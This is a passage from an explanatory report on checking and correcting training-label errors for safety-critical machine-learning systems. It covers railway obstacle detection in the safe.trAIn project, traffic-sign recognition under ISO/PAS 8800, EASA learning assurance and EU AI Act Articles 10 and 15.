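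The best method to pair with a detector is a careful human review of randomly chosen images. Because the images are chosen at random, easy errors are no more likely to be among them than hard ones. If the reviewers notice every error in these images, the share of those errors that the detector also flagged is a fair estimate of its recall. Using two automatic detectors takes less work, but developers should usually treat the resulting estimate as a minimum.

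### Four ways to deal with a flagged sample

The detection requirement gives developers two options, to exclude an image or have a person revise it. Read strictly, it does not allow them to keep a correct mask that happens to score below the threshold. A safety case should allow for four dispositions, because a flagged sample may be rare and correct . Each disposition needs a different record:

| Disposition | When it is appropriate | What to record |
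|---|---|---|
| Correct | The input is usable but the label is wrong | Old and new label, the rule it broke, who changed it and who checked the change |
| Remove | The input is damaged, irrelevant or planted | The reason, the conditions it shows and how many samples of those conditions remain |
| Keep | The label is right | Why the sample is correct despite the flag, and who decided this |
| Collect more | The sample is correct but the situation is too rare in the dataset | What is missing, how many new samples the model needs and whether they have arrived |

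Every record should also identify the sample, the dataset version, and the detector's version, threshold and score. Without the threshold, an assessor can't tell whether a short list of flags means that the data is good or that the threshold was set to flag very few samples. *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* proposes a store for everything that each development stage produces, including data, model parameters and evidence. This would let an assessor trace a test result to the exact dataset behind it.

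Developers can also use the records to find wider problems. If reviewers keep most of the flagged night images, the detector probably raises false alarms at night. If they correct the same mistake 50 times, the guideline probably needs to change, and the developers should search the unflagged samples for the same mistake.

### Why the model needs new tests

Correcting labels doesn't change a model that was already trained on the old ones, so the developers have to retrain it. Retraining can change the model's behaviour everywhere, including in scenes unrelated to the corrections. Suppose the old model missed the track in 10 of 1,000 test scenes and the new one misses it in 8. The new model may find the track in seven of the scenes where the old one missed it, but miss it in five where the old one found it. The totals don't show these new failures, so the developers should compare the two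 models scene by scene.

If they have also corrected labels in the test set, they need to score the old model again. Otherwise they can't tell whether the model or the test labels caused a difference in score. A sound procedure is to test the new model alone, then as part of the software in simulation, then on the real hardware and finally on a test track. The project's development process follows this order and ends with an independent assessment. *Towards a safe MLOps Process* lists an assessor's reuse of earlier results after a change as an unsolved problem.

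Repeated testing makes it more likely that a system that misses too many obstacles will pass. To show with 95% confidence that a system misses no more than 1% of obstacles, developers can test it on 299 independent scenes and accept it only if it misses none. A system that misses just over 1% passes this test almost 5% of the time. If developers keep retraining and testing on new scenes, and each version still misses just over 1%, the chance that one of them passes exceeds 50% after 14 attempts. The Landscape method involves this kind of repetition, since developers measure and improve the system until it meets the requirements. The safety case should therefore report every attempt, and the last test should use scenes that played no part in the earlier ones.

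### What the project achieved

Fraunhofer's team developed example safety cases for the track detector and for a component that combines data from several sensors. They drew each argument as a tree, with a safety goal at the top and measurable evidence at the bottom. Weiß, Drabek and colleagues report that there is no established procedure for judging whether a set of metrics is sufficient. The partners considered deriving one from existing standards but found them too abstract.

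*Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) goes through all 22 concerns on the project's list. It counts inaccurate labels among the concerns that existing methods can mitigate, and cites ECS and QI² among the methods for data problems. The published tests of these two tools don't fully support this assessment, because they measured neither recall nor the effect on a trained model. For untrustworthy data sources, the concern closest to planted samples, the paper relies on reviews and documentation.

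The project could not show that it had dealt with four of the concerns: the gap between synthetic and real data, unreliability in corner cases, uncertainty, and changes in the data over time. The failure on corner cases also weakens the argument about labels. A small cluster of wrong labels does the most damage in rare situations, and Zeller and Schnitzer write that the project still lacked methods to identify such situations.

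TÜV Rheinland carried out a trial assessment of the safety case. Röhrig reports that the obstacle detection did not yet perform well enough for its intended use and that the safety case was unconvincing in many respects. He criticises the choice of acceptance criteria and thresholds, and doubts whether the tests were representative and large enough. These objections also apply to x, ε and v, because meeting a requirement proves little if its threshold is arbitrary. He still considers the basic method promising if developers apply it more thoroughly. TÜV NORD came to a similar conclusion and asked in particular for better proof that the countermeasures work.

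Both companies point out that the project did not examine whether its software tools were fit for safety work. This matters for label checks too, because if a bug in the confident-learning software hid half of the flags, the developers would deal with the other half and believe they had met the requirement.

The assessment also led to a new part of the safety report, which the partners called "section 2½". It covers dangerous failures that tests revealed but the developers could not fix, often because any change to the training would have had unwanted side effects. Reporting these failures is more honest than retraining until they disappear from the test results. The section also gives developers a place to list groups of samples whose labels they could not check.

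No approval body has yet accepted a confident-learning threshold, a limit on residual errors or the Landscape method as a whole as proof that the training labels for a train's detector are good enough. Meller and colleagues explain that the project aimed for a prototype and the outline of a safety case, not a finished product. The railway software standard EN 50716 advises against machine learning for any function with a safety integrity level, so developers who use it anyway have to justify it case by case. In September 2025, Röhrig knew of no obstacle detection system that had fully taken over this task from a train driver.

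Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain InnoTrans Handbook* (2026) describes a train whose object detection can brake it automatically. It also describes tests of a Bosch system on Stuttgart's suburban railway in shadow mode, in which the system runs during normal service without controlling the train. Shadow mode could help find wrong labels. When the system and the driver react differently, reviewers can examine the scene and then search the training data for similar images with wrong masks. But if both overlook something, there is no disagreement to review, so the developers would still need to check random samples of the recordings.

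## Traffic-sign recognition under ISO/PAS 8800 and the rules for other sectors

The partners in safe.trAIn had to work out for themselves how to argue about training data. Since December 2024, car makers have been able to start from ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). A PAS, or "publicly available specification", is a document that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) can publish faster than a full standard. ISO/PAS 8800 applies to AI in the safety-related electronics of series-production road vehicles, except mopeds.

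*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), written for the British Standards Institution (BSI), applies the specification to a network that finds and reads traffic signs. In *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025) describe how their employer, the chip maker Qualcomm, would organise the same work.

### Seven steps and their documents

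ISO/PAS 8800 divides the life of a dataset into seven steps:

| Step | What developers do | What they document |
|---|---|---|
| Safety analysis | Look for faults in the data that could make the AI break a safety requirement, and for their causes | The analyses |
| Requirements | Write conditions that prevent or limit these faults | A dataset requirements specification |
| Design | Plan the sources, the metadata and the labels | The resulting plan |
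| Implementation | Collect, generate and label the data | The resulting dataset and records |
| Verification | Check the data against the requirements | The results of the checks |
| Validation | Check that the data suit the intended use | The results of the checks |
| Maintenance | Update the data when conditions change | The changes |

Developers must also define this life cycle in a document and link every dataset requirement to a safety requirement for the AI. Safety analysis comes first in the table but continues through the next three steps, because a new labelling tool can introduce faults that nobody could have foreseen when writing the requirements.

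### From missed stop signs to training images

Hawkins begins with a car that misses a stop sign. An analysis of the whole vehicle sets the number of stop signs it may miss per 1,000 miles. Engineers convert this into a requirement for single video frames, since each sign appears in many frames. In the example, the network must detect a stop sign on the car's path in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres. The probability of a false detection must be below 1% per frame, and the network must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

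A per-frame error limit works well if errors are independent. A network that misses 5% of frames at random will miss all five frames in a run of five only about once in three million runs. But wrong labels can produce errors that persist. A network that has learned to misread a certain sign at dusk will probably misread it in every frame. If all signs appear in equally many frames, a network that misses one sign in twenty every time it appears, and recognizes all the others, still meets the 95% requirement.

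Hawkins next combines the three requirements into one, a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs. Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve, so a detector that finds 90% of the signs without false alarms and never finds the rest scores exactly 0.90. That detector fails the 95% requirement on the same frames. Hawkins notes that developers have to justify the threshold, but he doesn't justify 0.90 in his example.

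From these performance requirements come five requirements for the data. The dataset consists of about 52,000 images from German roads in 43 classes, although the car is meant for the United Kingdom:

| Data requirement | Check in the example |
|---|---|
| The images represent those of the car's own camera | The cameras differ, but have comparable performance and the same resolution |
| All signs are signs found on UK roads | The team looks for images of other signs and removes them |
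| Each box contains the whole sign, even a partly hidden one | Annotators receive training, and the team checks a random sample of boxes |
| Every sign in the UK regulations has equally many samples | The team merges rare wildlife signs into one class and leaves out surplus speed-limit signs |
| The data cover each viable combination of weather, light, obscuration and damage | The team analyses the distribution and adds synthetic images where there are too few |

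The third row contains the only requirement on label accuracy, and it covers only bounding boxes. A stop sign labelled "yield" meets the requirement if its box is correct. The requirement also sets no maximum box size, so a box around the entire photograph meets it.

The last requirement is hard to meet because there are so many combinations of features to cover. Hawkins lists six features with three or four levels each, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. Covering all of them for 43 classes would take more than 74,000 images, even with only one image per combination in each class. Many combinations are not viable, such as strong glare in the dark, but the developers would have to list the exclusions and justify them.

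The document is meant to illustrate a single round of development, so gaps are to be expected. But a real project that copied its data requirements would have no protection against wrong classes.

### One wrong speed limit

The number of images and classes matches GTSRB, the German collection used in the poisoning tests. GTSRB contains about 30 consecutive frames of each sign, filmed as the car approached it. An annotator who labels a whole sequence at once can therefore mislabel about 30 images with one mistake.

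Suppose one sequence shows a "30" sign at dusk and has the label "50". Hawkins mentions speed limits as relevant to safety but writes requirements only for stop signs, so the developers would have to add the whole chain themselves. It might look like this:

| Stage | Entry for this fault |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The car drives at 50 where the limit is 30 |
| Safety requirement for the AI | The network reads a sign as a higher limit in fewer than x% of frames |
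| Safety analysis of the data | An annotator gives a sequence the wrong number, and the network learns to misread dim signs |
| Dataset requirement | At most r% of the speed-limit sequences have a wrong class, in each lighting condition |
| Check | A second person reads the largest image of every sequence |
| Evidence | Sequences checked, errors found, corrections made and the dataset version |

Checking a random sample of images, as in the example, is an inefficient way to find this fault. Reviewers would have to look at about 4,900 of the 52,000 images for a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the 30 faulty ones. Checking one image from each sequence takes only about 1,700 images and covers every sign. Neighbour comparisons such as ECS may miss the fault because the same mistake is repeated in so many images.

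Hawkins sets aside 20% of the images in each class for internal testing. If the team picks them at random, about six of the 30 mislabelled images end up in the test set and 24 in the training set. The network learns the mistake from the 24 and is scored as correct when it repeats the mistake on the six. Abbaspour and colleagues list spreading consecutive frames across training and test data as a common breach of independence, one of the dataset properties in ISO/PAS 8800. Splitting the data by sequence avoids this breach. Hawkins also uses a separate verification dataset from people who took no part in development, but it reveals the labelling error only if it contains dim "30" signs.

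The move from Germany to the UK could also introduce a systematic error. A German "50" sign means 50 km/h, while the similar-looking British sign means 50 mph, or about 80 km/h. If the class is called "50 km/h", every label in it is correct for Germany and wrong for the UK. Reviewers following the original labelling guide would approve them all. The safety analysis should therefore cover what each class means as well as the individual labels.

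### Where automatic checks enter

Abbaspour and colleagues describe a "data flywheel", a cycle in which a company collects data, labels them, trains a network and uses the network's errors to improve the data. Early in the cycle, software chooses which recordings to keep by looking for outliers and for samples that differ between the training and test sets. The purpose at this stage is to select useful recordings rather than to delete unusual ones.

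In Qualcomm's pipeline, networks produce many of the labels, and reviewing them by hand is slow because the errors are unpredictable. After annotation, an automatic check therefore searches for mistakes using two general-purpose models: SAM, which outlines objects, and OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP. Such models may be less likely to repeat a mistake that is specific to one company's annotators. If the finished system later makes a wrong prediction or reveals a labelling error, annotators relabel the sample and the team retrains the network. The paper shows where a label check fits into development but gives no precision or recall for it.

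Much of this is Qualcomm's choice. Hawkins's list of the specification's requirements makes the difference clear:

| Subject | Required by ISO/PAS 8800 | Proposed by Abbaspour and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Finding faults | Safety analyses of the data that identify faults, causes and possible effects | Four established methods of hazard analysis |
| Limiting faults | Dataset requirements with countermeasures, linked to the AI's safety requirements | Numerical limits, such as at least 10,000 fully annotated images |
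| Checking the data | Verification and evidence of its results | Automatic label checks, rule-based checks and software that looks for anomalies in the data |

One of the four methods, the hazard and operability study, uses guide words such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to help experts think of deviations. Applying "wrong" to the class of a speed-limit sign leads directly to the fault described above. However, the method depends on the experts' judgement and does not show how often a fault occurs.

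The paper's example requirements are easy to test, but they hardly check whether labels are correct. Under one requirement, a dataset of 11,000 images fails if only 9,500 are annotated but passes if all are, even if every annotation is wrong. Another requirement limits the hidden part of a pedestrian to 70%, so a test case with 70.1% fails, although annotators can hardly estimate this share to a tenth of a percentage point. This rule may also do harm by creating a missing label if someone deletes the annotation of a pedestrian who is 75% hidden but keeps the image.

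Abbaspour and colleagues also reviewed nine datasets, simulators, studies and tools for evidence of the properties in ISO/PAS 8800. They count documented labelling rules, quality checks or measured label errors as evidence of accuracy. They rated none of the nine "explicit" for accuracy, and rated the four real-world driving datasets only "partial". Most publications describe their data as high-quality without reporting an audit of the labels. The ratings reflect documentation more than the data itself. For example, KITTI is rated "explicit" for correctness, although Penquitt and colleagues found thousands of missing boxes in it.

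### AMLAS: are the requirements sufficient?

Hawkins groups his data requirements under relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness. The same four headings appear in AMLAS, guidance on machine learning in autonomous systems that he and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021. AMLAS applies across industries. It divides development into stages and provides an argument pattern for each stage, which is a template of claims that developers fill in and support with evidence.

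Developers have to support the claim that the datasets meet the data requirements, and the claim that these requirements are sufficient for the model's safety requirements. In the traffic-sign example, an assessor could accept that every box contains its sign but object to the second claim because no requirement covers the sign's class.

Training on equal numbers of each sign helps a network learn the rare ones, but on real roads some signs are far more common than others. Hawkins therefore advises against balancing the verification data in the same way. Developers who drop surplus speed-limit images should pick them at random, because dropping the most suspicious ones could remove most of the signs filmed at dusk.

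### Learning assurance in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its approach learning assurance. Aircraft software normally follows a V-shaped process, in which engineers work down from requirements to code and then up through tests at each level. In *MLEAP*, a research project for EASA that ended in May 2024, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues describe how learning assurance turns the V into a W. The added strokes cover data management, training and checks on the trained model. They include independent verification of the data and the learning process, so data checks continue after training starts.

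EASA began publishing concept papers on this process in 2021, aiming to make datasets correct, complete and representative. The 2024 issue extended the guidance from systems that assist people to systems that make decisions under human oversight. Under the papers, applicants write data quality requirements, which cover the annotation process, and verify the data against them.

The newest texts are still proposals:

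- In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Unmanned Airspace, a news site, reported that a second notice would follow in 2026 to apply them to the rules for each area of aviation.
- In June 2026, EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper, which adds advanced automation and reinforcement learning. Comments closed on 12 August.

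EASA (2026) summarised its position in a September paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific. It said applicants should provide evidence of controls on how they collect, select and label data, and on the quality and representativeness of that data. The amount of evidence should match the risk.

Under a principle in the same paper, an AI-based tool may need no qualification, meaning a formal demonstration that it is fit for its purpose, if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without such verification, the tool needs qualification to a level that matches the risk. Whether a label-error detector needs qualification therefore depends on how people use it. If a person reviews each flagged image and the detector only sets the order of review, a mistake does little more than waste time. But if developers treat the unflagged images as correct,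 they rely on output that nobody has verified. The detector would then need qualification under this principle, and its recall would be the most important thing to demonstrate.

*MLEAP* examined more than 80 publications and tools for judging whether a dataset is complete and representative, and tested the most suitable on air traffic control speech, photographs of aircraft damage and collision avoidance for drones. The methods for speech produced no helpful results. The others were useful, but no tool isolated even some of the 15 or more factors that influence completeness and representativeness, and all of them needed expert analysis. The tests did not focus on wrong labels, but they support EASA's preference for several kinds of evidence over a score from one tool.

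### Articles 10 and 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act required data for high-risk systems to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". No large dataset could literally meet this requirement. Article 10 of the Act adopted in 2024 requires data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the system's purpose. Providers must also manage annotation, labelling and cleaning properly, and identify any data gaps or shortcomings that prevent compliance.

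The qualification makes the requirement closer to a condition on effort than a condition on the data, so how much effort is enough seems to depend on the tools available. A provider with 1% wrong labels may comply if finding the remaining errors is impracticable, while one with 0.5% may have difficulty explaining why it never ran a free detector that takes an afternoon. This is an interpretation, and courts and authorities may disagree with it.

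Article 15 covers planted samples by requiring high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to change their behaviour. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning of training data or pre-trained components. The provision on pre-trained components would apply to any sign reader that starts from published weights. The provider chooses the measures but would still have to show that the assumptions behind a poisoning detector hold for the data in question. Abbaspour and colleagues leave protection against unauthorised changes to datasets to future research, so a company that followed only their framework would have little with which to meet this requirement.

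Neither article directly binds the makers of trains, cars or aircraft. Under Article 2(2), only a few provisions apply to high-risk AI in products covered by the laws in Section B of Annex I. That section includes the EU's laws on railway interoperability, motor vehicle approval and civil aviation (for drones only). Articles 102 to 109 instead amend the sector laws to make the Commission take the AI Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under them. Article 108 does this for aviation, and EASA presents its 2025 proposal as a response to it. Medical devices are in Section A of the 2024 text, so Article 10 applies directly to an X-ray classifier that counts as high-risk.

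The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, has since postponed the high-risk duties. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), it took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to the uses listed in Annex III, such as safety components in road traffic management, and the later one to AI in regulated products. Neither date is a deadline for trains or cars to meet Article 10, because for them the duty has to come from the sector's own rules.

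A European standard could make Article 10 more concrete. If the Commission publishes a reference to such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, providers who follow it are presumed to meet the requirements it covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been working on a standard for dataset quality and governance, prEN 18284, which was still a draft at the end of 2025. They have already adopted ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), part 4 of a series on data quality. It describes how organisations of any size can manage the labelling of training data. However, its adoption as a European standard does not by itself create the presumption.

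### Who has to justify the threshold

Articles 10 and 15 do not specify a method for detecting harmful samples or a tolerable share of wrong labels. Neither do the data requirements that Hawkins lists from ISO/PAS 8800, or EASA's summary of its approach. ISO explains in the introduction to ISO/PAS 8800 that AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for detailed requirements to guarantee an acceptably low risk, so the document sets out principles for making an argument specific to each project.

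This is reasonable, because the same error rate can be harmless in one dataset and dangerous in another. But it leaves the developer to choose and justify the detector, its threshold and the acceptable residual error rate. The developer cannot replace these justifications with a reference to ISO/PAS 8800 or the AI Act, and an assessor or approval authority has to decide whether they are good enough.

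In the traffic-sign example, the justification would have to relate a limit on wrong labels to the limit of 5% missed frames. Retraining on deliberately degraded labels, as proposed for the track detector, could show how the two are related. Suppose the network misses 3% of frames at dusk after training on accurate labels, 4% when 1% of the dusk sequences are labelled with the wrong class, and 5.5% when 2% are. A limit of 1%, but not 2%, would then be defensible for that pattern of errors. A random check of the real dusk sequences, like the one for the track masks, could show whether the dataset meets the limit.

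The developer has an interest in a generous limit because it also pays for the relabelling. Hawkins asks for independent people to create the verification data, and the same independence would be useful in setting the limit. At the least, the developer should record the limit and the reasons for it before anyone reviews the labels, so that nobody can adjust the limit to fit the errors they find.
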